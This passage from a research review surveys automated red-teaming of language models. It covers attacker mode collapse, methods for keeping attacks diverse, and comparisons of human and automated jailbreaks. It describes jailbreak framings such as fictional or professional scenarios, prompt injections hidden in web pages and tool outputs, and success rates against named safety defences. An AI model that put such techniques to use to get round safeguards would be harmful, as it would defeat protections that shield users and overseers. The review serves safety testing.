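The attacker loses nearly all its variety, while its success rate rises by less than five percentage points. This narrowing is hard to reverse, probably because training can only reinforce attacks that the attacker writes, and after 48 updates only 3% of groups contain a success from family B (last column).

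*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in models trained on problems with checkable answers. A type of solution with a small early lead appears more often in the samples, so it gets more reinforcement and appears more often still. As the other types become rare, their expected influence on training approaches zero. This can happen even when the types earn equal rewards, because chance gives one an early lead. An attacker could therefore stop using a family of attacks that works as well as the one it keeps.

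The usual way to limit this repetition is to penalise the attacker for drifting from the original model, as Perez and colleagues did. In the two-family model, an attacker that maximises its success rate minus w times this penalty produces the two families in a ratio of e^(0.1/w). A weight of 0.1 leaves family B with 27% of the attacks, but a weight of 0.02 leaves it with less than 1%. The result is as sensitive to the weight as it was in Perez and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

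Theoretical work gives further reasons to doubt that the penalty is enough to prevent narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to narrow, and that the penalty opposes this pressure without removing it and needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when rewards are simply success or failure, a weak penalty lets the model collapse towards ever fewer valid outputs. A strong penalty prevents the model from improving much. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a penalty weak enough to allow large improvements, and finds that it pulls the model back strongly only after the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially.

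### Unpredictable wording with the same few strategies

In June 2026, a Microsoft team tested whether an attacker would stay varied if training kept its wording unpredictable. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents their training method, AdvGRPO. The team trained attackers with 7 to 14 billion parameters against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old and also served as the judge. Their best attacker succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests in conversations of up to five turns, but the attacks increasingly relied on a narrow set of framings.

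The team tried two remedies that act on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. Token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is, usually falls during this kind of training. One remedy gave the attacker a bonus for keeping the first five tokens of each attack unpredictable, since the opening tends to determine the strategy. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), adjusts the size of training updates so that those raising entropy balance those lowering it.

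For the comparison, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter attacker for 200 steps, changing only the remedy. Each copy then wrote eight attacks for every request in a test set.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
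| Mean cosine distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO made little difference to any of the results. The entropy bonus improved both measures of variety but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. It was also hard to tune, because raising its maximum strength from 0.10 to 0.15 made the attacker write incoherent text.

The researchers read samples of the attacks and found less improvement than the measurements indicate. The attacker nearly always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel, both without a remedy and with OPEFO. With the entropy bonus, it also invented documentaries, screenplays, training courses and security consultants, but it still placed every request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker narrows at the level of strategies, because the reward favours any framing that works and provides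 no incentive to look for another.

That conclusion relies on reading samples, since the team did not count strategies. Someone who treats fiction and professional roles as separate families could reasonably say that the bonus restored some variety. The set-up may also have contributed to the narrowing, because the attacker was given a written description of an attack strategy and rewarded partly for following it.

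### How much variety an attacker loses

An experiment published in November 2026 removed this complication. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) gave the attacker a harmful request and the context of an authorised safety evaluation, but no strategies or examples, and rewarded it only for success.

The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, trained alongside a small defender, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 requests. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on a sample of the successful attacks and learned to refuse them. Tava ran this procedure three times, with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates in each run.

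To track variety, Tava defines attack diversity retention (ADR), which compares the spread of the trained attacker's attacks with the spread before training. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. If d_b(u) is the mean cosine distance between the attacks on request b after u updates,

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where both sums run over the same requests. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as at the start, and an ADR of 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. Because the distances are between attacks on the same request, differences in subject between requests don't inflate the score.

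| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 95% interval | 0.57–0.70 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.57–0.70 |
| Final ADR, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Requests broken by the first attack, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests broken by the first attack, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Hypothetical framing as a share of successes, after training | 79% | 63% | 32% |

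All three attackers became far more successful and lost 37% to 39% of their spread. Near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, rose from less than 5% of attacks to between 13% and 21%, so filtering them out would have left most of that loss in place.

The loss of variety came late. In two of the runs variety rose at first, with ADR reaching 1.41 after one update in one run and 1.66 after two updates in the other. ADR did not fall below 0.75 in any run until the tenth update or later. A developer who checked variety only near the start could have concluded that training was making the attacker more inventive.

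Runs 1 and 3 had the same ADR but differed in their mix of strategies, as the last row of the table shows. Tava used an automatic labeller to sort successful attacks into seven families, including hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment. This family made up 79% of the successes at the end of run 1. In run 3 it made up 32%, and three other families made up between 17% and 30% each. The attacks in run 3 had grown more alike in meaning without settling on one strategy, at least according to the labeller's categories.

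Part of the fall in ADR comes from longer attacks. Encoders tend to place long texts closer together than short ones, and in two of the runs the average attack roughly doubled in length. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the final scores to about 0.7, which is still a clear loss. The intervals are somewhat too narrow, because Tava stopped training after seeing that ADR had fallen below 0.75 in every run.

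### Where the narrowing begins

Attackers may repeat themselves because the defender learns to refuse more attacks, leaving fewer that still work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by training one attacker against a frozen defender. Two other attackers trained alongside a learning defender, as before, but the third attacker's learning rate was half the usual, so that each update changed it less.

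| | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 12 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Learning defender, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker facing the frozen defender narrowed first, so narrowing doesn't require a changing defender. By the end, the two attackers with the normal learning rate had lost about the same amount of variety. Tava concludes that the defender's updates delayed narrowing by about six attacker updates but didn't prevent it.

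The size of that delay is uncertain. Each version of the experiment ran only once, and the ADR scores with the frozen and learning defenders already differed by 0.16 after two updates, although the two versions had been identical until then. The score of 0.891 also looks unusually high, since ADR after 12 updates was between 0.70 and 0.76 in the three earlier runs, which used the same procedure. The frozen-defender result of 0.496 is well below all of these, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

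The lower learning rate seems to have preserved variety mainly by slowing the attacker down. After 12 updates, only 16% of its attacks succeeded. Later, when 40% to 60% succeeded, its ADR averaged 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.87 to 0.93 at the same success rate for the attacker with the normal learning rate and a learning defender.

Tava's records suggest that narrowing begins with the reward. In all 72 attacker updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, so training that favoured success favoured a narrower set from the first update. A new attack was also 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. This advantage was about the same against frozen and learning defenders, and it did not noticeably shrink after a learning defender's updates. Those updates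 were small, though, and a defender that learned faster might have changed the result.

The attacks' opening words show how much repetition an advantage of this size can produce. Around the middle of training against a defender that was also learning, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks. In the last four iterations, the most common opening appeared in 83% to 88%. Late in training, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, while all other attacks, which had become rare, still succeeded 52% of the time.

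This resembles the two-family model, but it happened faster. Even with a starting share of 16% and a gap of 14 percentage points, the favoured family would reach only about 57% in the model after 14 updates. One likely reason is that each of Tava's updates consists of up to 64 smaller training steps. The model also predicts that a family with more than its share of successes will grow at the next update, but the correlation between excess successes and growth was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). It was stronger in the later experiment, at 0.30 to 0.65. The attacker may be learning particular openings and phrasings more than whole strategies.

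A measure of shared wording would have missed this change. Tava also calculated a distance based on three-word sequences, which is 1 if two attacks have none in common. It started at 0.95 and stayed within a few per cent of that value throughout, while the mean cosine distance between attacks on the same request fell from 0.21 to 0.11 in both versions with the normal learning rate. The attacks shared so few three-word sequences from the start that the word-based distance was already close to its maximum.

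It is unclear why some attacks succeed more often than others. The defender may have a real weakness, or the judge may wrongly count certain phrasings as successes, in which case the attacker is partly learning to fool the judge. Tava used one automatic judge, whose verdicts nobody checked by hand, and measured all distances with a single encoder. It did not measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely, or change the reward to see whether narrowing stopped, so the evidence that the reward causes narrowing is indirect.

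The 2026 attackers had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-Red. But size alone is unlikely to keep an attacker's output varied, since the 2022 attacker that repeatedly produced attacks about invisibility had 280 billion parameters.

Researchers outside Microsoft have found narrowing in other attackers too. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two existing methods that use GRPO to train attackers to write prompt injections. Both include measures to keep the attacks varied, based on how unpredictable the tokens are or how much the texts differ. But the attackers could satisfy these measures by rewording a few strategies, and the range of strategies they covered stopped growing early in training.

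## Methods that keep attackers diverse

Researchers have tried to keep attackers from repeating a narrow range of attacks by rewarding them for novelty, assigning them many goals, having them fill a grid of categories with attacks, or patching the target so that old attacks stop working. Others have changed how the attacker samples its attacks, or collected strategies from real users.

Most of these methods date from 2024 and 2025, and researchers tested them on models that are now several generations old, so the success rates are useful mainly for comparing methods tested under the same conditions.

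### Paying for novelty

In reinforcement learning, curiosity means an extra reward for reaching situations the learner has not met before. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to attackers. Their method adds a memory of every attack written so far to the usual attacker, target and classifier. For an attack x that draws the reply y, the attacker learns to maximise the average of

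R(y) − β × drift − λ₁ log π(x) + λ₂ B_words(x) + λ₃ B_meaning(x)

- R(y) is the classifier's score for how toxic the reply is.
- The drift penalty is the same kind that Perez and colleagues used, and it keeps the text close to natural language.
- π(x) is the probability that the attacker gives to x. Its negative logarithm is larger for unlikely text, so this term, the entropy bonus, rewards unpredictability.
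- B_words(x) is the negative of the Self-BLEU score of x against all earlier attacks.
- B_meaning(x) is the negative of the cosine similarity between x and all earlier attacks.

The weights β and λ set how much each term counts.

The two B terms depend on the memory of past attacks, so they fall when the attacker repeats itself. Suppose one attack has a toxicity score of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.8 to past attacks, while a second has a score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2. If the reward were just toxicity minus similarity, the first attack would earn 0.1 and the second 0.4. The attacker would then favour attacks like the second until they filled its memory. An entropy bonus can't have this effect because it ignores what the attacker wrote before.

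Hong and colleagues used a very small attacker, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Against another GPT-2, it drew about as many toxic replies as an attacker trained without the novelty terms, and its attacks were more varied by both Self-BLEU and embedding distance. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it beat that baseline on both success and variety. Most of the improvement came from the novelty terms. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised the variety of embeddings and left Self-BLEU unchanged, and neither strengthening the drift penalty nor sampling more randomly matched the full method.

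The attacker also found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B chat to give replies that a classifier rated as toxic, although the model's published toxicity rate on a standard test is 0%. Two examples in the paper make this result less impressive, because the replies are absurd but few people would call them toxic. The classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply telling the user that becoming a doctor was unrealistic for a language model, and 51% to a reply denying that college football was a real activity.

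In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the method against the same Llama 2 model and found no successful attacks. They used a different judge, Meta's Llama Guard, which may explain much of the disagreement. The method is also sensitive to the weights in its reward. If the novelty terms count for too much, the attacker can earn its reward with new attacks that fail. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights may depend on the model and the task.

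### Separating the goal from the attack

An attacker that is free to cause any harm can choose the easiest one every time. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) prevents this by assigning the attacker specific goals. A language model writes a long list of varied goals, or extracts them from an existing dataset of harmful requests. For each goal, it writes a criterion, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. A second model checks replies against the criterion, and its probability of answering yes becomes the reward for that goal. The goals only have to be varied, because training will make the attacks effective.

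The attacker then trains on sequences of five attacks per goal. It sees its earlier attacks and whether they worked, and from the second attack on it earns a diversity reward:

diversity reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attack in the sequence

Ordinary embeddings would mostly reflect subject matter here, so the researchers find the directions in the embeddings that the goals account for, remove those directions, and treat what remains as style. In the earlier snack example, this would mean ignoring the numbers for home and school and comparing only those for strategy.

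The total reward multiplies the scores for success, diversity and length, so the attacker can't neglect any of them. An attack with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity earns 0.09, while one with 0.5 for both earns 0.25. Adding the scores would have given both attacks 1.0. The length score penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise seem more varied by padding them with irrelevant text. The first attack in each sequence has no earlier attack to differ from, so it earns a reward for staying close to an example of its goal instead.

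Beutel and colleagues tested several attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, with OpenAI's moderation classifier as the judge. Both diversity scores below are based on cosine similarity, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
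| Trained on varied goals, one attack at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Trained on sequences, paid for overall diversity | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Trained on sequences, paid for style diversity | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training on varied goals lowered the success rate by seven percentage points and raised both diversity scores about sixfold. The sequences raised diversity further but lowered success somewhat more. The comparison with the curiosity attacker is imprecise because its success rate varied by 42 points either way between training runs. Its diversity scores may also overstate how varied its attacks are, since the researchers found the attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye".

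Most attacks in this experiment did not meet the criterion for their assigned goal. Only 15% of attacks from the single-attack version met it, and only 3% from the sequence versions. This is probably because the success score averaged the criterion with the moderation classifier's result, so an attack could miss its goal completely and still get half the score. Much of the variety in the table must therefore come from something other than the planned variety of harms.

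The method worked more as intended for prompt injections hidden in web pages and tool outputs, where the criterion was the only measure of success and the attacker had no easier target. On goals not used in training, the untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, the single-attack version 32%, and the two sequence versions 42% and 35%. Overall diversity stayed between 0.20 and 0.23.

### Filling a grid

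Quality-diversity search is a branch of evolutionary computing that looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used it to search for attacks without training an attacker. They drew up a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack, and the search repeats five steps:

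1. Pick an attack from the grid at random, and pick a different cell to improve, with a preference for cells whose attacks are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit the new cell, first changing the harm and then the style.
3. Discard the new version if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge model compare the reply with the one that the cell's current attack drew.
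5. Keep whichever attack drew the more harmful reply.

An attack that works in one cell can become the starting point for attacks in many others. The search did worse when it wrote every attack from scratch, and also when it only rewrote attacks within their own cells.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked on Llama 2 7B chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked on two other small open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues also compared the search with PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model keeps revising an attack on a single request, using the same model for rewriting in both. The grid search produced 66 successful attacks on 41 of 100 harmful requests, against PAIR's 14 attacks on 11 requests, and its Self-BLEU was lower (0.51 against 0.74). Llama Guard judged whether these attacks succeeded. A stricter classifier counted only eight attacks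 from the grid search and one from PAIR as successful, so the ranking of the two methods is much more certain than the size of the gap.

A full grid can still contain very similar attacks. When the researchers left out step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The categories overlap, so slightly edited copies of one effective prompt can fill many cells. The search also files each attack under the rewriting model's target cell without checking whether the new version has that style.

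Samvelyan and colleagues list two further limits: people have to fix the categories in advance, and the grid's size caps the number of attacks. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes the cap by keeping every attack that qualifies for a cell. The categories are still fixed, so an attack style that nobody listed has no cell.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses a similar grid to train attackers. The grid has 14 categories of harm and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells, and four small attackers divide the styles among themselves. At each training step, an attacker receives a cell and writes an attack for it. Judge models then supply the three parts of its reward:

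reward = probability of the assigned harm × probability of the assigned style × toxicity score

An attack with a toxicity score of 0.9 receives a reward of at most 0.09 if the judge assigns only a 10% probability that it has the assigned style. The attacker therefore gets little reward for repeating a familiar attack that doesn't fit that style. Every 400 steps, the method reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it produces most often. It also stores past attacks by cell, so that common styles can't displace rare ones in the training data.

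The table gives the share of the 154 cells that each method reached. A cell counts as covered even if its attack is weak.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search without a trained attacker | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Attacker trained for success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Attacker that samples in proportion to reward | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on examples labelled by cell | 75% | 83% | 82% |
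| Four attackers with the full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The full method covers nearly the whole grid, but fine-tuning one attacker on labelled examples covers about as much as the best rival method. The number of attackers made little difference. For Gemma, two covered 96% of the grid and eight covered 98%. Telling the attacker which cell to aim for seems to matter more than having several specialists. The plain grid search started from weaker data than the trained attackers, which probably explains part of its poor result.

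*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also adds up the toxicity scores of the best attack in each cell. On Llama 3.1, the total is 102 for the full method and 80 for the attacker that samples in proportion to reward. The average per filled cell is about 0.7 for both, so the full method filled more cells with attacks of about the same strength. GPT-4.1 judged style during both training and the final test, so the attackers could have learned its quirks. When the researchers had a different model relabel the styles, the full method's total fell only from 102 to 96.

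### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to produce the attack with the highest reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose three attack families, each treated as a single attack, have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning converges on the first. A GFlowNet produces each with a probability equal to its reward divided by the total of 1.8, which is 50%, 33% and 17%.

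Lee and colleagues trained their attacker this way by minimising the loss

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes attack x, R(x) is the reward, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward. If the attacker writes the first family 80% of the time, the loss for that family is (log(1.8 × 0.8 / 0.9))², or about 0.22. At 50% the loss is zero. Writing the best attack too often is an error in this scheme, just as writing it too rarely is.

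Real families contain many wordings, each with its own reward, and a family's share of the samples depends on the sum of those rewards. A strategy with thousands of possible phrasings can therefore still crowd out one with a handful. Proportional sampling guarantees variety among high-scoring texts but doesn't take their strategies into account.

It also has to cope with the fact that most texts fail. Failed attacks have low scores, but there are so many of them that strictly proportional sampling would produce mostly failures. Lee and colleagues therefore raise the score to the power 1/β, and multiply it by a term that favours natural language. A small β brings back much of the problem that the method was meant to solve:

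| Score of the family | Maximiser | Proportional, β = 1 | Proportional, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 98.3% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 33% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 17% | 0.002% |

In their experiments, values of β between 0.01 and 1 produced attackers that were either successful or varied, but not both. They solved this by adding a second stage of training. They saved every attack from the first stage that passed thresholds for both toxicity and natural wording, then trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them, giving an attack that barely passed the same weight as the best one. This stage took less than 5% of the training time.

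The second stage greatly increased the attacker's success rate against models with safety training. Against Gemma 2B, the attacker succeeded 12% of the time after the first stage and 85% after the second. An attacker trained only for success reached 98% but wrote almost identical prompts. Against Llama 2 7B chat, the two-stage attacker succeeded 63% of the time, with a mean cosine distance of 0.68 between its attacks.

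Noisy rewards cause further trouble. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, report that this kind of training is unstable, and that the unreliable rewards in red teaming speed up mode collapse. They avoid estimating Z by comparing attacks in pairs. Z is the same for both attacks, so it cancels out, and the attacker only has to satisfy

log p(x₁) − log p(x₂) = log R(x₁) − log R(x₂)

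They also filter out comparisons affected by noise, and add a safeguard against gibberish that happens to score well.

### Patching the target during the search

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that proportional sampling still concentrated on weaknesses that were easy to find. One attacker kept rephrasing a question about how to locate a person's home. To prevent this, they let the attacker train for a while, then train the target to refuse all the attacks found so far. They then reset the attacker to its original weights, clear its memory, and have it search the patched target for new attacks. After five rounds, they train a final attacker on the successful attacks from every round.

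In Tava's experiments, a target that kept learning delayed the attacker's narrowing but did not prevent it. Active Attacks lets each attacker narrow but restarts it after each patch, so the next one tends to narrow onto a different weakness. The pooled collection covers all of these weaknesses.

To compare Active Attacks with plain proportional sampling, Yun and colleagues trained two copies of a small target, each to refuse one method's attacks, then tested each copy against the other method's attacks. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the plain method's attacks, while the plain method succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks. The first figure is more informative than the gain of more than 400 times that the paper reports, because that ratio has such a small denominator. Both methods sent the same number of queries, and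 the patching added only about 6% to the training time.

Yun and colleagues also noticed that attacks could be far apart in cosine distance and still fall into a few categories of harm, so they used a Llama Guard model's labels to measure how often two attacks belonged to different categories. Curiosity rewards and plain proportional sampling did fairly well on cosine distance but poorly on this measure, while Active Attacks did well on it. The labels cover only the subjects of the attacks, so they don't show whether the strategies varied too.

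The method requires permission to retrain the target, or at least a copy of it, which rules out most outsiders. The experiments used targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and retraining a frontier model after every round would cost far more. A patch could also be too broad. If the target learns to refuse every question about addresses, the attacker cannot discover a second, quite different way to get an address out of the original model.

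### Collecting strategies from real users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gets its variety of attacks from people who had already tried to get around chatbots' safeguards. The researchers searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for messages that a moderation classifier had flagged. They kept the roughly 16,850 that drew harmful answers from a model with light safety training. They read about 200 of these to make a starting list of 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in every message and described any new ones. It recorded 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their descriptions.

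The method generates attacks without training the attacker. It picks several tactics at random and has a language model apply them to a harmful request. One filter then removes attacks that have drifted off topic, and another removes those that have become harmless.

The researchers tested the method on 159 harmful requests. Besides the usual success rate, they measured how often a method found at least one, two, three, four and five clearly different attacks on the same request within 30 tries, and averaged the five results. A method that always finds one attack but never a second scores 20% on this measure.

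| Method | Vicuna 7B, usual success rate | Vicuna 7B, five-attack score | GPT-4, usual success rate | GPT-4, five-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics from real users | 93% | 88% | 80% | 60% |
| PAIR | 94% | 60% | 79% | 45% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 19% | not tested | not tested |

AutoDAN is an evolutionary method that starts from jailbreaks written by people and improves a single attack. It nearly matches the other methods on the usual success rate, but it almost never finds a second, different attack. The five-attack score shows this clearly, although it relies on embeddings to determine which attacks differ.

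*WildTeaming at Scale* compares its 5,688 clusters with 162 clusters in a sample of PAIR's attacks, but that sample contained 400 prompts, about a fortieth of the number behind the 5,688 clusters. PAIR's prompts had fewer tactics each (4.6 against 6.3), so users seem to be more inventive, though by less than the cluster totals suggest. A library of past attempts also goes out of date as developers block its tactics, and it will contain few ideas for products that did not exist when the conversations took place, such as agents that read email.

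### What each method varies

| Method | Wording | Strategy | Harm | Who supplies the categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty rewards | Rewarded directly | Only by chance | Only by chance | Nobody |
| Varied goals and sequences of attacks | Partly | Rewarded through a measure of style | Assigned, but the attacker may ignore it | A language model or an existing dataset |
| Grid search | Filter against near-copies | Assigned | Assigned | The researchers |
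| Attackers trained on a grid | Not targeted | Assigned and checked | Assigned and checked | The researchers, with judge models to apply them |
| Proportional sampling | Indirectly | Only by chance | Only by chance | Nobody |
| Patching the target | Indirectly | Not measured | Indirectly, as refusals build up | Nobody, except to measure the result |
| Tactics from real users | Indirectly | Drawn at random from a library | Fixed by the list of requests | Past users, with GPT-4 to sort their tactics |

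Methods without categories could find a strategy that nobody has described, but their rewards don't distinguish a new strategy from a new phrasing. A grid makes that distinction and can show a developer which combinations the search has not reached, but only for the strategies on its list. A sensible team might therefore use both, and add a row to the grid whenever an open-ended search finds a strategy that doesn't fit.

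Comparisons between the methods favour whichever method was designed to do well on the measure being used. Attackers trained on a grid score best on coverage of that grid, and the attacker rewarded for style diversity has the highest style diversity of any trained attacker. Having people sort the attacks into strategies would be slower but fairer, and few of the experiments did this.

### Success, variety and realistic wording

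Variety and success compete because an attacker has a limited number of attempts, and each can use either the best known attack or a less certain one. Realistic wording makes the problem harder. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures for an attacker that works from written safety policies instead of a list of harmful requests.

The first is coverage, the share of the 112 combinations of 14 policies and eight languages that the attacker covers. The attacker writes 10,000 prompts for each combination, which counts as covered if more than 1,000 of them succeed and differ enough in wording. Coverage is partly a measure of success, because an attacker that succeeds 9% of the time in every combination would score zero.

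For diversity, the researchers take 1,000 successful prompts for each combination, sort them by embedding into topics, and average the number of topics. Fidelity is how closely the prompts resemble what real users write. It relies on perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on real user messages and calculated

fidelity = perplexity of real messages / perplexity of the attacks

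averaged over the policies. If real messages have a perplexity of 40 and the attacks have 80, fidelity is 0.5.

An attacker can raise coverage by relying on one very effective strategy, which lowers diversity. It can raise coverage or diversity by using phrases that no ordinary user would type, which lowers fidelity. Hu and colleagues expect these conflicts to grow as models become safer, since fewer attacks will work.

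Their system has a separate control for each measure. To raise coverage, they fine-tune the attacker to prefer its highest-scoring prompts to a random selection of the rest. To raise diversity, they remove near-duplicates from that training data, and in the second half of each run they show the attacker a prompt that has already worked and tell it to choose another topic. For fidelity, they blend the attacker with the model of real users as it writes:

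probability of the next token = (1 − α) × attacker's probability + α × user model's probability

If the attacker gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the user model gives it 0.1, setting α to 0.4 gives a combined probability of 0.4. A higher α makes the attacks more realistic but less successful. The developer can change α without retraining anything.

Hu and colleagues report that fine-tuning can improve all three measures until any further gain on one worsens another. Even without fine-tuning or human-written strategies, writing thousands of prompts and keeping the best succeeded against Llama 2 7B 78% of the time on a set of fixed harmful requests, compared with 60% for the best of five earlier methods.

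The right balance depends on what the attacks are for. Hu and colleagues suggest putting coverage first when looking for unknown risks, diversity first when collecting data for safety training, and fidelity first when estimating how often a product will misbehave with its actual users. Fidelity matters less when the concern is deliberate attackers, who don't need to sound like ordinary users. It still has some value there because simple filters can catch gibberish. In the tests on Vicuna, attacks from GCG, which optimises strings of tokens using the target's internals, had a perplexity of about 4,060, compared with about 9 for attacks built from real users' tactics.

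## Whether diverse attacks find more failures and train safer models

Developers who want varied attacks usually expect that the attacks will reach more of a target's failure modes, that the attackers will do better on harms and targets they have not trained on, and that models trained on the attacks will resist new ones better. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, an attacker might find a hundred new failures, and the target might learn from training to refuse all hundred attacks but still fail against a different attacker.

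### Reaching more failures

Kwon and colleagues trained copies of one small model in different ways and had each copy write 1,024 attacks on the same target. They then grouped the successful attacks by embedding similarity.

| Attacker | Success rate | Groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for success only | 92% | 3 |
| Trained with novelty rewards | 37% | 4 |
| Samples in proportion to reward | 94% | 18 |
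| Samples in proportion to reward, stabilised | 93% | 134 |

The stabilised attacker succeeded about as often as the one trained only for success, but its successes fell into 45 times as many groups.

The 134 groups may not be 134 different failure modes, because embeddings mostly reflect subject and phrasing. A better test is to repair the failures that one attacker found and see which of another attacker's attacks still work, since those must exploit failures that the repair did not fix. When Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse the ordinary proportional sampler's attacks, the stabilised attacker still succeeded 23% of the time, and its successes formed 43 groups. When they trained it to refuse the stabilised attacker's attacks instead, the ordinary sampler succeeded only 0.03% of the time. The extra variety therefore included real failures, though probably fewer than the 134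 groups suggest.

Counting categories of harm is closer to what a developer cares about, but it gives every category equal weight. In examples from Yun and colleagues, Active Attacks, which patches the target during the search, reached six of eleven categories, while the other trained attackers each reached only one. One of its six examples is a question about the usual treatment for tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. A single failure that helped someone make a weapon would matter more than hundreds like this one.

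None of these coverage figures are weighted by severity, so they don't address the objection that severe harms matter more than many trivial ones. A developer could assign weights, or search for varied attacks that elicit one severe harm. Variety is still useful in that search, because blocking one attack does little good if others still produce the same dangerous answer.

### People and automated attackers

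*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), by Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, compared human red-teamers with six automated methods. The comparison used 240 harmful requests and several defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Up to three experienced red-teamers worked on each request, and each had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer through conversation.

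| Defence | Best automated method | Six automated methods combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5% | 8% | 52% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6% | 10% | 75% |
| DeRTa | 35% | 68% | 88% |

Together, the six methods succeeded on 1.5 to 2 times as many requests as the best one alone. The pattern was similar for 43 questions on hazardous biology, put to a model whose developers had tried to remove that knowledge. The best single method recovered 5 answers, all six together recovered 11, and people recovered 22. The six methods' separate counts add up to 18, so the answers they recovered overlapped only partly. Some of the gain from combining methods comes from having more tries.

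The gap between people and machines is harder to interpret because the red-teamers could use several turns of conversation, whereas the automated methods had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two. Still, the results show that a defence's performance against automated attacks can be a poor guide to its performance against people. A fourth defence, Cygnet, had a 0% attack success rate in its developers' automated tests, but people broke it on 70% of the requests.

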